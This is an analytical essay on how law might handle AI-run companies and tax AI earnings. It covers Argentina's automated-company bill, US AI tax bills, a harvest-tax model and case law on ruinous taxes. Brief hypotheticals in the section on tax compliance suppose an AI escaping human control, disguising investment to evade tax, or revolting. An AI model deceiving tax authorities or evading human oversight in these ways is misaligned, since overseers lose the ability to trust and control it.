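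The bill's text is more modest. According to Infobae's *Sociedades automatizadas y responsabilidad penal* (2026), Article 14 defines an automated company by its staffing, as one that carries out its business without needing employees "or human resources for its ordinary operation". Ámbito's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita*, an article in favour of the bill, describes the result as a conventional legal person with partners and a founding document that uses algorithms where other companies use employees. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, gave CNA the example of supermarkets without cashiers. Since the company has partners, they are entitled to its profits, and nothing in this arrangement lets the AI keep them.

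Under the Argentine government's bill, a program like ChatGPT would gain no legal personality, and the company using it would hold the rights, duties and assets. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports this correctly, but some news reports do not. Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, for example, describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI.

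Sources disagree on whether the original bill required a human administrator. Corporate lawyers told CNA that it did, and that administrators who let AI make decisions would still have to supervise the outcome. But iProfesional cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the text sent to the Senate as allowing a board made up entirely of AI agents. That would break with existing Argentine law. As El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains, every company must currently have persons in it, whether humans or companies that humans represent. For DAOs, article 260 expressly requires human legal representatives.

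In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced an amendment that would make someone answerable for every automated company, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). If the first text had plainly required a human administrator, she would have had little need to amend it, so the researchers' reading deserves some weight. Her amendment may also leave a gap. She spoke of human beings being responsible, but El Día reports that a legal person could fill the role. That could be another company, and it would then be unclear who runs that company.

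### Who pays when an automated company does harm

Under article 14 the company answers with its own assets for damage that its algorithms or AI agents cause. This at least prevents the company from blaming its software. It doesn't ensure that the company has any money. The bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic, whose proposal included insurance, supervisory bodies, a human committee that would share the company's liability, and an off switch. Pessarini reports that the bill specifies none of these. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, suggested to CNA that AI agents should also have a digital ID. (A separate proposal, the "A-corp", would use a special kind of company to identify them.)

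The gap is wider in criminal law. Argentina has held companies criminally liable for bribery since 2018, but the statute assumes that a human offered or promised the bribe. Infobae gives the example of an automated company whose software pays a foreign official to win business, without any human offering or promising the bribe. The lawyer Pablo Serdán makes a similar point in Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros que marcan referentes*, describing the result as a theft without a thief. A prosecutor could still charge someone who built the system in order to pay bribes, but it would be much harder to convict an administrator who had merely failed to notice what the software was doing.

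### Harari's criticism and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times* on 7 June. He said he had warned the World Economic Forum that governments might one day grant legal personhood to AI models, but had not expected it within four months. He mainly objected that these companies could own assets, hire people, trade abroad and go to court with no human answerable for what they did. On X he added that they might create enormous wealth but would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

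Harari also used the Dutch East India Company to argue against Milei. The company served its shareholders, not the people it ruled, and it built Batavia, its colonial headquarters, on the burnt ruins of the Javanese city of Jayakarta. Harari warned that if Milei hoped to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam, he might instead make it a new Batavia.

Milei replied on X that he was already preparing an answer to try to calm Harari's fears. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, told Letra P that his reply to Harari showed a philosophical commitment as well as an economic one, and she called his plan the most radical deregulatory approach to AI in the world. Pessarini reports that Milei was still promising "limited liability" for AI companies when he visited the United Nations in September.

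Harari's criticism fits Milei's article better than it fits the bill. Under the bill, an automated company would have human partners or other companies behind it, and on the lawyers' reading a human administrator too. His worry about accountability is still reasonable, because the company could have very little money and its administrator could understand very little about the software. The Dutch East India Company is weaker support for that worry, because humans ran it at every level. Its history is evidence that limited liability and distant shareholders can be dangerous whether people or software manage a company.

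As of December 2026, the bill appears to be still in the Senate. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reported that senators began their hearings in late June. The governing party revived the stalled debate in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), but the bill was still in committee in late September. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) reports votes from a marathon session in November on matters such as gambling, rural vandalism and primary elections, but not company law. Some of the resistance to the bill is unrelated to AI. The provincial Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* objects that parts of the bill could intrude on the powers of the provinces.

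### The same $1,000 under four regimes

The table shows where the T-shirt agent's $1,000 goes under each arrangement. The last row assumes that the Argentine bill applies and that an administrator has to supervise the AI.

| Regime | Who holds title | Who can spend the money | Who is sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's default | The operator | The operator, or the agent with the operator's permission | The operator, and perhaps the developer |
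| A statute like Ohio's H.B. 469 | Whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating the agent | That person or company; the agent may not control an account | The owner or user, and the developer for defects |
| An algorithm-controlled LLC | The LLC | The algorithm | The LLC, and perhaps the human who set it up |
| The Argentine bill | The automated company | The company's AI systems, under an administrator; the partners can take the profit | The company, and perhaps an administrator who failed to supervise |

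Suppose one of the designs copies an illustrator's work and she wins $5,000 in damages. Under today's default she can collect from the operator, who may have to pay out of savings. Ohio's bill would leave her in much the same position, though it would make it harder for an operator to let an agent hold its own wallet. If the defendant is an algorithm-controlled LLC whose only asset is its $1,000, she loses the other $4,000 unless she can show that the founder was personally at fault. An Argentine automated company with the same balance would also leave her $4,000 short, a loss that Kargieman's compulsory insurance could have covered.

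Some scholars want AI systems to own property because they think it would make people safer, but only the LLC without members comes close to letting an agent keep what it earns. Even then, the state that chartered the company can dissolve it if nobody files the annual report or pays the fee. Creditors would then be paid first from the $1,000, and the rest would probably go to the state as unclaimed property because there are no members to receive it.

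## How could a government tax what artificial beings earn?

A government can tax the money an AI agent brings in without first deciding what the agent is. Suppose again that an agent sells $1,000 worth of T-shirts. The government could tax the company that sells access to the model, the shop's operator for using it, or, if the law changed, the agent itself on its $1,000. The main AI tax bills before the United States Congress would tax companies that sell or use AI. Taxing an AI as an earner in its own right is still an academic idea, though two economists have worked out what the best rate would be.

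### Who pays under the current proposals

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the taxes by who would pay them. The payers include data centre operators, chip importers, employers, investors and heirs, but no AI system. Even the entry called "AI personhood" is listed under taxes on AI companies and business users. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, explains that most plans tax the use of AI because an AI system has no legal capacity to pay.

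A tax on selling AI and a tax on using it often cost the customer the same, because the seller can add the tax to its price. The two differ when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, because there is no sale to tax.

Some proposals tax data centres or their electricity use rather than AI models. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate's tax committee in 2027, has drafted a similar tax. The law firm Akin suggests in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) that Congress is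 more likely to cut the industry's tax breaks than to pass Wyden's whole package. A data centre would owe the electricity tax whether or not the AI agents running in it earned anything.

### H.R. 10044 and the unemployment rate

The U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 6 August 2026. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, a company would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, whichever is higher.

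A developer that processed $1 billion worth of tokens and charged customers $1 billion for them would owe $30 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than 2% of the token value. If it charged only $500 million for the same tokens, it would owe $20 million, because 2% of the token value is more than the $15 million calculated from its revenue. The token calculation limits how much a company can cut its tax bill by selling AI below its market value.

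Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they rise with unemployment. PRIA identifies the measure as U-4, an official rate that also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. It doesn't count someone who loses a job to software and retires early. U-4 would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, so AI companies could face a higher tax just as their customers were cutting back. PRIA notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

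The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says the agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and others for work such as building housing and caring for children. PRIA adds that the jobs must be full-time, with health coverage and paid family leave, and that up to a fifth of the money could pay for training. A natural person would have to do the main duties of each job, so a city couldn't take a grant and assign those duties to an AI agent.

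If the T-shirt operator bought $100 of model access to make the $1,000, the developer would owe about $3. It would owe the same amount if no shirts sold, because H.R. 10044 taxes what users pay for AI rather than what an agent earns. For an open-weight model, Casar's office says the company deploying it would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so an operator who had never employed anyone would probably owe nothing.

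The House has referred the bill to two committees, and PRIA records no votes on it. It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. The bill's sponsors could therefore reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress, though President Trump could still veto it.

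### S. 4825 and payment in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 4825), would collect shares instead of money. A company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The bill also covers AI data centres, the hardware inside them and advanced robotics, so it is broader than the tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

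*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the bill's tax a one-time tax. This is only partly right, because a company that later issued more shares, even to its own staff, would have to give the Treasury an equal number. New investors would know this in advance and would presumably pay less for their shares or invest elsewhere. The bill would therefore discourage some future investment as well as taking a share of past gains.

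A seven-member commission would vote the Treasury's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. If the fund held $7 trillion, that would come to $350 billion a year. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends, and Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit yet.

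BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June 2026. It can't become law as a Senate bill, because the Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House. Its supporters would need a House version, or a House tax bill to attach it to.

### Is an AI tax a good idea at all?

The usual case for taxing AI starts with governments' dependence on taxing wages. Ramzanali writes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. The law taxes capital more lightly, so if software takes over a lot of paid work, the economy could grow while tax revenue fell. Osmonbekov quotes Bill Gates's complaint that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". She also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models a reasonable solution,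 though not one in his own economic interest. Collecting it would be fairly easy, because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as an article in The American Prospect points out.

The standard objection is that most AI is a business input. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that a tax on the chips, power and data centres behind AI raises costs before anyone has produced a final good, and that these costs build up as products pass from firm to firm. A token tax has the same problem when businesses pay it. If a design program uses a taxed model, the T-shirt shop pays more for the program, and its customers pay more for shirts without seeing the tax, which could differ considerably between two shirts sold at the same price.

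The economists Korinek and Lockwood accept this point in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), although they expect governments to need new taxes. They would tax tokens that people use for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription at home, and exempt business use while humans are still the main consumers. H.R. 10044 has no general exemption for business use. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge one argument for taxing business use, which is that it could steer companies towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them.

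That argument requires lawmakers to know which AI replaces labour and which complements it. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* stresses that AI sometimes does one and sometimes the other. The legal scholars Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extended a leading economic model of automation to test policies under both possibilities. They concluded that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile", according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026). H.R. 10044 partly answers this objection because its rate isn't fixed, but its base rates would apply even if AI had displaced no workers.

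Some critics would rather change ordinary taxes. The Tax Foundation opposes writing tax law for "outlandish" AI scenarios and favours taxing consumption more. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy cites, expect that a specific AI tax would slow adoption and might not raise enough money, so they would revise how all capital is taxed. Changing ordinary taxes seems the better approach for now, since the profits from AI go to human shareholders, whom governments already know how to tax. It stops working if AI systems keep what they earn and reinvest it, because then there are no wages, dividends or consumer spending to tax.

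### The 1909 tax on corporations

To tax an AI as an earner, a government needs a taxpayer it can bill. The United States has already taxed one kind of created person, the corporation, on its own income. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, holding that a tax on income from property was a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. In 1909 Congress imposed a 1% tax on corporations' net income above $5,000, but described it as an excise, a charge for doing business as a corporation.

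Stella Flint was the guardian of Samuel Stone, a boy with an interest in the Stone Tracy Company of Vermont, and she sued to stop the company from paying. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911) the Supreme Court upheld the tax. It reasoned that Congress was taxing the privilege of doing business in corporate form, and that income was only the measure of that privilege. A partnership across the street could sell the same goods and owe nothing, but it lacked a corporation's permanence and limited liability. Congress could charge for those advantages even though a state had granted them. (The corporate tax also began as a Senate amendment to a House bill, and the Court accepted that too. S. 4825 could take the same route.)

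If the law created AI persons, *Flint* would make a tax on them easy to defend. If Congress or a state gave an AI system limited liability and the right to own property, Congress could tax it for those advantages. Today's AI agents have neither. In *Taxing Robots*, Oberson (2017) was early to link legal personality to taxation, arguing that it could give robots an "electronic ability to pay".

In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) propose giving programs such as ChatGPT legal personhood like a corporation's. The owner would put each program in its own company, and the tax rate on the program's income would depend on the harm it did. In Michigan Law's *Regulating Autonomous AI Through Taxation*, Avi-Yonah explains that raising the ordinary corporate tax would be a poor substitute, because most of the companies concerned also earn money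 from things other than AI. Putting each program in its own company would solve this problem by separating its income from the rest. The owner would still bear the tax, however, because the owner would receive whatever was left after it, even if ChatGPT were the legal taxpayer.

Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* suggests that taxing an AI program would, in theory, require legal personhood. Congress could probably come close to taxing one without granting it personhood. Federal law already taxes trusts and estates as separate taxpayers, with a trustee or executor filing the return. A similar rule could make the T-shirt operator file a separate return for the agent's $1,000, which would be taxed at its own rate. Utah's ban on AI personhood would not stop Congress from passing such a rule.

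Since 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment has let Congress tax incomes without dividing the tax among the states, so an AI income tax would no longer need the reasoning in *Flint*. A yearly tax on an AI system's capital might still need it, because a tax on property can still count as direct. S. 4825 calls its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity", which is close to the approach of the 1909 corporate tax. A court could still decide that taking half of a company's shares is seizing property rather than charging for a privilege.

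### A tax on an AI that owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood ask what a government should do if AI systems produce most of the economy's output and consume much of it. They compare the AI systems' capital to a growing tree, which will yield less later if people harvest too much now. A harvest tax is a yearly tax on the capital of autonomous AI systems, set so that the capital keeps growing and people can tax it again.

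In the model, one AI owns all the capital, K. Each unit of capital yields A in a year, including the capital left at the end. The AI's own patience is γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the tax rate is τ. Each year runs as follows.

1. The AI produces A·K(t).
2. It spends a share (1 − γ) of this on its own goals. The government can't tax that spending, and it does people no good.
3. The government takes a share τ of the remaining γA·K(t) and gives it to people, who have no other income. Human consumption is therefore c(t) = τγA·K(t).
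4. The rest becomes next year's capital, so K(t+1) = (1 − τ)γA·K(t).

The AI spends the same share whatever the tax rate is. This follows from the assumption that its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. A tax makes saving less rewarding, but it also makes the AI poorer in future, which gives it a reason to save more. Under this assumption, the two effects cancel exactly.

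People value consumption in the same way, and they value each year β times as much as the year before. A β close to 1 means that they are patient. The government chooses τ to make the sum of βᵗ·ln c(t) over all future years as large as possible. Since capital in year t equals [(1 − τ)γA]ᵗ·K(0), only two parts of that sum depend on the tax rate:

ln τ / (1 − β) + β·ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first part rises with the tax, because people get a larger share every year. The second part falls, because each year's tax leaves less capital for all the years after it. The best rate is the one at which a small increase adds as much to the first part as it takes from the second:

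1 / [τ(1 − β)] = β / [(1 − τ)(1 − β)²]

Multiplying out gives (1 − τ)(1 − β) = βτ, so **τ\* = 1 − β**. With β = 0.96, the best tax rate is 4%. Neither the AI's productivity nor its goals affect this rate.

The 4% tax applies to all the capital the AI has left after its own spending, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profit. If the AI starts with $100 and γA is 1.2, it has $120 before tax. The government takes $4.80, almost a quarter of the $20 gain, and $115.20 remains for next year.

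A more patient society should tax less, because leaving capital with the AI increases later tax revenue. If β is 0.98, the best rate is 2%. In the same example, a 2% tax raises $2.40 in the first year, half as much as the 4% tax. But capital grows faster under the 2% tax, and after about 34 years it raises more money each year than the 4% tax.

Korinek and Lockwood also give a formula for people who are less willing to accept low consumption now in return for high consumption later:

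τ\* = 1 − β^σ·(γA)^(σ − 1)

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures that willingness. It equals 1 in the simple version. With σ = 0.5, β = 0.96 and γA = 1.2, the formula gives 10.6%, which they round to 11%. People who expect to be far richer in future have less reason to go without today, so they harvest more. Korinek and Lockwood regard values of σ below 1 as the most realistic, which makes 11% a better guide than the 4% they emphasise. The AI's productivity now matters as well. If its capital doubled every year before tax, the same formula would give about 31%. (A rate that took more than the capital's growth would shrink the AI instead of harvesting it.)

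S. 4825 is the closest to a harvest tax among current bills. Its fund would own half of each company and spend 5% of its value each year, which is like taking 2.5% of the companies' total value. The comparison is rough because human investors would own the other half, while people in the model have only the tax revenue.

A government could start with the existing corporate tax, which already applies to non-human legal entities, but Korinek and Lockwood note that it would need changing. Companies can deduct the wear on their equipment and the interest on their debts, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital, the return investors need before they will invest at all. A harvest tax is meant to tax that return. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rent, such as a monopoly's extra profit, at rates approaching 100%. Economic rent is income above what is needed to bring a resource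 into use, so taxing it would not discourage investment, but it is hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks.

### Would the AI pay, stay and count?

A serious problem with the model is that it assumes the AI will pay whatever tax the government sets, even though the AI makes all the economy's investment decisions. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why an AI that humans no longer controlled would "allow" them to tax it, and doubts that taxation would mean much in such a world.

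Weinzierl thinks that if humans are still in charge, a tax on AI capital would be less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. In a very rich economy, some lost investment would be a minor worry. He also argues that taxes on capital owners help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax theory leaves out.

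Korinek and Lockwood offer other readings of their "AI entity" that partly avoid his objection, and the tax is most plausible under these readings, where the AI isn't really autonomous. The entity could stand for a handful of human owners who already have more than they can consume, and a government could tax those people. It could also be a system that a government or non-profit runs for human benefit, which would pay out a share (1 − β) of its resources each year.

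Even an obedient AI might try to pay less tax. The government can't tax what the AI spends on its own goals, so an AI could save money by passing off investment as such spending. Bogenschneider (2020) discusses a likely AI preference for income taxation at high rates. An AI that reinvested everything might owe little under such a tax if it allowed generous deductions for investment.

In the model, the AI also cannot move abroad, whereas real data centres can be built in another country. According to Leddy, the Tax Foundation warned that two of the current data centre proposals could drive investment overseas. If each 1% of tax also drove about 1% of the remaining capital abroad every year, the best rate in the simple version of the model would fall from 4% to about 2%.

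Korinek and Lockwood give the AI's own welfare no weight. This is harmless for today's chatbots and for human owners who already have more than they can consume, but it matters a great deal for a being with moral status. In the model, the government leaves such a being some of its capital only because people will want to tax it again later.

If the government counted the AI's satisfaction equally with people's and discounted both at the same rate, the best tax would again be about 2%. Some tax would be needed because people would otherwise have nothing to live on. But if there were a hundred such beings for every person and each counted equally, the best rate would be only 0.04%. These figures follow from the same equations, but Korinek and Lockwood don't calculate them. The figures also depend on the assumption that spending benefits an AI as consumption benefits a person, and nobody knows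 whether that would be true.

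## Could a tax drive artificial beings out of existence?

A tax could drive artificial beings out of existence if they earned only what it cost to run them. If a being's earnings after tax no longer cover its chips and electricity, nobody has a financial reason to keep it running. American courts would probably let a legislature set the tax that high, because they have rarely struck down a tax merely for being ruinous.

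### Why pay would fall to running cost

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if engineers could model a human brain piece by piece and run the model on a computer. Such an "upload" would act like the original person and could do the same job. It could also copy itself, and the copy could start work without a childhood or any training.

Suppose an upload who works as a contract lawyer earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. She may decide that a copy of her would find life worth living on far less than $50 an hour, and an investor would lend the copy the money for its hardware. The copy would then compete with her for clients, as would the next thousand copies. Hanson argues that lawyers' pay would soon fall to about the lowest wage that any capable upload would accept. This would happen even if most uploads refused to copy themselves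 on those terms, as long as a few were willing and didn't collude to keep wages up.

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage would have to cover the cost of the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. The training share could be tiny. If training one lawyer cost $1 million and there were a million copies of her, each copy would have to earn back only a dollar.

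This is the old Malthusian argument that population outgrows production until wages reach subsistence. An article on Econlib about Hanson's later work calls that model a colossal failure for biological humans, but accepts it for minds that people can copy like software. The distinction seems right, because raising a human worker takes about twenty years, while a data centre could start a thousand copies in an afternoon.

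Nobody has made an upload, but the argument mainly depends on workers being cheap to copy. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reaches a similar result for intelligent machines in general, which at first raise human wages but can eventually lower them. The argument also applies whether the workers or their owners keep the pay, because a company that owns its AI agents will run another one whenever the agent's work sells for more than the agent costs to run.

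The argument is weaker where copying is restricted. A developer with the only model that can do a certain job can charge well above running cost, and Hanson expects some families of copies to limit their own numbers so they can do the same. Both would have a surplus that a government could tax.

### A 25% tax on earnings

Suppose a being costs $1.00 an hour to run, and competition keeps the price of its work at $1.00 an hour. If the government then takes 25% of its earnings, the being keeps only 75 cents, which doesn't cover its costs. The price has to rise to about $1.33 for the being to keep $1.00 after tax.

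Customers will buy less at the higher price. Economists measure how much less by the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of −2 means that a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 2%. For a price rise as large as this one, the exact calculation is:

hours after tax ÷ hours before tax = (1 / 0.75)⁻² = 0.5625

Hours worked therefore fall by about 44%. If each being works the same number of hours as before, there is work for about 44% fewer beings. The table applies the same calculation to other tax rates, starting from 1,000 hours of work.

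| Tax on earnings | Price per hour | Hours worked | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 1,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $1.33 | 563 | $188 |
| 50% | $2.00 | 250 | $250 |
| 90% | $10.00 | 10 | $90 |

Revenue is highest at a tax rate of 50%. Raising the rate further brings in less money and leaves fewer beings running, so a government that only wanted money would set the rate at 50%.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. If it were −0.5, the 25% tax would cut hours by only 13%. Demand will be more sensitive to price where customers have an alternative. If a human would do the same job for $15 an hour, nobody would pay a being more than that, and any tax above about 93% would end its work. If the elasticity were −2, the 3% tax in Representative Casar's bill would cut hours by about 6%.

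Under a tax on profit, by contrast, a being that could deduct its running costs would have no taxable income at $1.00 an hour. A harvest tax would also collect little from it, because it has no growing capital. The danger comes from taxing a being's gross earnings when it needs all of them to keep running.

A tax could also reduce how much work beings do without reducing their number. Hanson told io9 that running a mind twice as fast would cost twice as much, so a being might survive the 25% tax by running at 56% of its old speed. An owner could also suspend a being and wait for the tax to change. But an owner who cares only about money has little reason to pay to run slow minds or store suspended ones, and deleting them is cheaper.

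### Taxing scarce land and power

A tax on economic rent would leave the number of beings unchanged. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* suggests that land and energy will probably be the main limits on production in the long run, because investment can't expand them. If so, much of the income in an economy of copied workers could go to the owners of good sites.

Suppose 40 cents of the $1.00 hourly running cost is rent for a site with its own hydroelectric supply, and the site has no other use. If the government takes half the rent in tax, the landlord keeps 20 cents an hour, which is still better than leaving the site empty. The landlord can't raise the rent to cover the tax, because the beings already pay as much as they can afford. The price of their work therefore stays at $1.00, and the same number of them keep running.

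This works only if the supply is fixed. People can build more power stations, so a tax that took away the return on building them would mean less power and fewer beings. Representative Salinas's electricity charge would raise running costs, as a token tax does.

Hanson would rather tax uploads than ban them, and give the money to people who lose out. He concedes in a footnote that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. He also thinks "especially heavy" taxes on uploads might be unwise, because groups cut off from the rest of society are more likely to rebel, and he extends that warning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. A tax on site rents seems better in both respects, because landlords would pay it.

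A tax on earnings would also reward people for hiding copies. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes this point about minimum wages. If a mind costs $10 a year to run and its work sells for $100, many people will be tempted to run enslaved copies in secret. The 25% tax would create a smaller gap between price and cost, 33 cents an hour, which anyone running untaxed copies could keep.

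### The power to destroy

The best-known statement about ruinous taxes, "the power to tax involves the power to destroy", comes from Chief Justice Marshall's opinion in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), issued the same year as his Dartmouth opinion. Congress had chartered the Bank of the United States, and Maryland taxed banks that its own legislature had not chartered. Marshall held that Maryland couldn't tax the federal bank, because federal law is supreme over state law and a state could otherwise use taxes to defeat it.

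Under *McCulloch*, Ohio therefore couldn't tax a federal agency's AI system out of existence. The case doesn't protect a private company's system from such a tax, or any system from a tax imposed by Congress.

Congress used a tax in this way after the Civil War. State-chartered banks had long issued their own banknotes, and Congress wanted to replace these notes with a national currency. It had been taxing state banknotes at about 1% a year, but in 1866 it imposed a 10% tax on any bank that paid them out. The Veazie Bank of Maine refused to pay until the tax collector, Fenno, was about to seize its property. It then paid under protest and sued.

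The bank lost *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869) in the Supreme Court. The majority said that a legislature answers to voters, not to courts, for an oppressive tax, and that Congress could in any case restrain state banknotes under its power over the currency. Two dissenters thought the tax could destroy the states' power to create banks. State banknotes soon disappeared, though many state banks survived by taking deposits. An AI company might similarly survive a tax that ended one use of its systems.

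In a later case about notes issued by the city of Little Rock, the Supreme Court explained that the 10% tax fell on using the notes as money, not on the notes themselves. A legislature could likewise tax the work an AI system does rather than the system itself, which would help the tax avoid the constitutional problem with direct taxes on property.

The margarine case went further, because Congress had no power over margarine like its power over currency. Margarine is naturally white, and customers wanted it to look like butter. Congress taxed white margarine at a quarter of a cent a pound and artificially coloured margarine at ten cents. McCray, an Ohio dealer, had bought a fifty-pound package of yellow margarine with stamps for the lower rate. He argued that the higher rate would destroy the industry to benefit butter makers.

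In *McCray v. United States* (1904), a majority of the Supreme Court upheld the tax on coloured margarine and refused to examine Congress's motive or the size of the rate. It assumed for the sake of argument that courts should strike down a tax whose sole purpose was plainly to destroy "rights which could not be rightfully destroyed". That didn't help McCray, because a state could ban coloured margarine outright without violating anyone's fundamental rights. On this reasoning, a legislature could tax an AI system out of existence if it had the power to ban it.

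### Telling a tax from a penalty

The Court has sometimes found that a federal "tax" was really a penalty. In 1918 it struck down a federal law against child labour, holding that Congress could not regulate factory work. Congress responded with a tax of 10% of a company's yearly profits if the company employed children below certain ages. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court struck down the tax too, because it looked more like punishment than revenue collection. A company owed the tax only if it knew that the children were under age, and it then owed the full 10% whether it had employed one child for a day or hundreds all year. Labor Department officials could also inspect its factories.

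The Court later became much more lenient. In 1937 and 1953, it upheld payments just because they raised some revenue, as the National Constitution Center explains. The modern test comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned a payment the Affordable Care Act required from people without health insurance. Congress had called it a "penalty", but the Supreme Court (2012) said the label doesn't decide the constitutional question.

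The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* describes the Court's approach as functional, meaning that judges look at how a payment works. The Court held, five to four, that the payment in this case was a tax. It usually cost much less than insurance, and people owed it whether or not they had knowingly broken a rule. The tax authority collected it, it raised money, and people who paid it had done nothing unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts did not say exactly how punitive a payment must be before it stops being a tax.

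Cooter and Siegel (2012), in *Not the Power to Destroy*, propose a clearer line between a tax, which reduces an activity but lets enough of it continue to raise revenue, and a penalty, which prevents almost all of it and raises little. By that standard, the 25% tax on AI earnings is clearly a tax. The 90% rate is probably a penalty because it would eliminate 99% of the work, although it would still raise $90. Courts have not adopted this theory, and under the cases from 1937 and 1953 that $90 might be enough for the 90% rate to count as a tax.

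The distinction would rarely protect a commercial AI system. Justia's *Purposes of Taxation* notes that Congress may use a tax as a penalty when it has a separate power to regulate the same subject. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes most AI services sold online. The distinction might matter for someone who ran a being at home and sold nothing, though the Court has let Congress ban home-grown marijuana under the commerce power.

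State legislatures don't need a specific grant of power to tax or regulate. In 1934 the Court upheld Washington State's tax of fifteen cents a pound on butter substitutes, although the seller said the tax had ended its business there. But states can't favour their own companies over those from other states, and a federal law forbids them to impose discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A state that taxed online AI services but not the same services offline could violate that law.

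Free speech protections could limit the taxing power of both Congress and the states. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. A developer could argue that a tax aimed at chatbots burdens speech in the same way, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Apart from such claims, a legislature could probably tax commercial AI systems out of the market wherever it could ban them.

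### Who could challenge the tax

The company that owed the tax could challenge it, but it would normally have to pay first and sue for a refund, as the Veazie Bank did. The Supreme Court could hear *NFIB* before anyone had paid because this rule covers only taxes and Congress had called the payment a penalty. Paying a ruinous tax first could bankrupt the company. But courts generally let someone who owes a tax on many separate transactions pay it on one and sue over that, which would help a company taxed on each sale.

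An AI system couldn't challenge the tax in court, and its operator might not want to. If the operator could switch to cheaper, untaxed software, it might prefer to delete the system and save the legal fees. A customer who had grown attached to the system would probably have no claim, since the customer doesn't owe the tax.

If AI systems had standing, they could bring their own cases, but they might well lose. The Veazie Bank was a legal person with good lawyers, and it lost. A legal person's right to own property doesn't protect it from a tax it can't afford.

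A being with a natural person's rights would have a stronger case. It could cite the concession in *McCray* and argue that a tax designed to end its existence destroys a right that no free government may destroy. The Court enforced a similar limit for humans in 1943, when it struck down a licence tax on Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious books door to door, because a town can't charge people for exercising a constitutional right. Taxes meant to drive out foreigners are also questionable because of their purpose.

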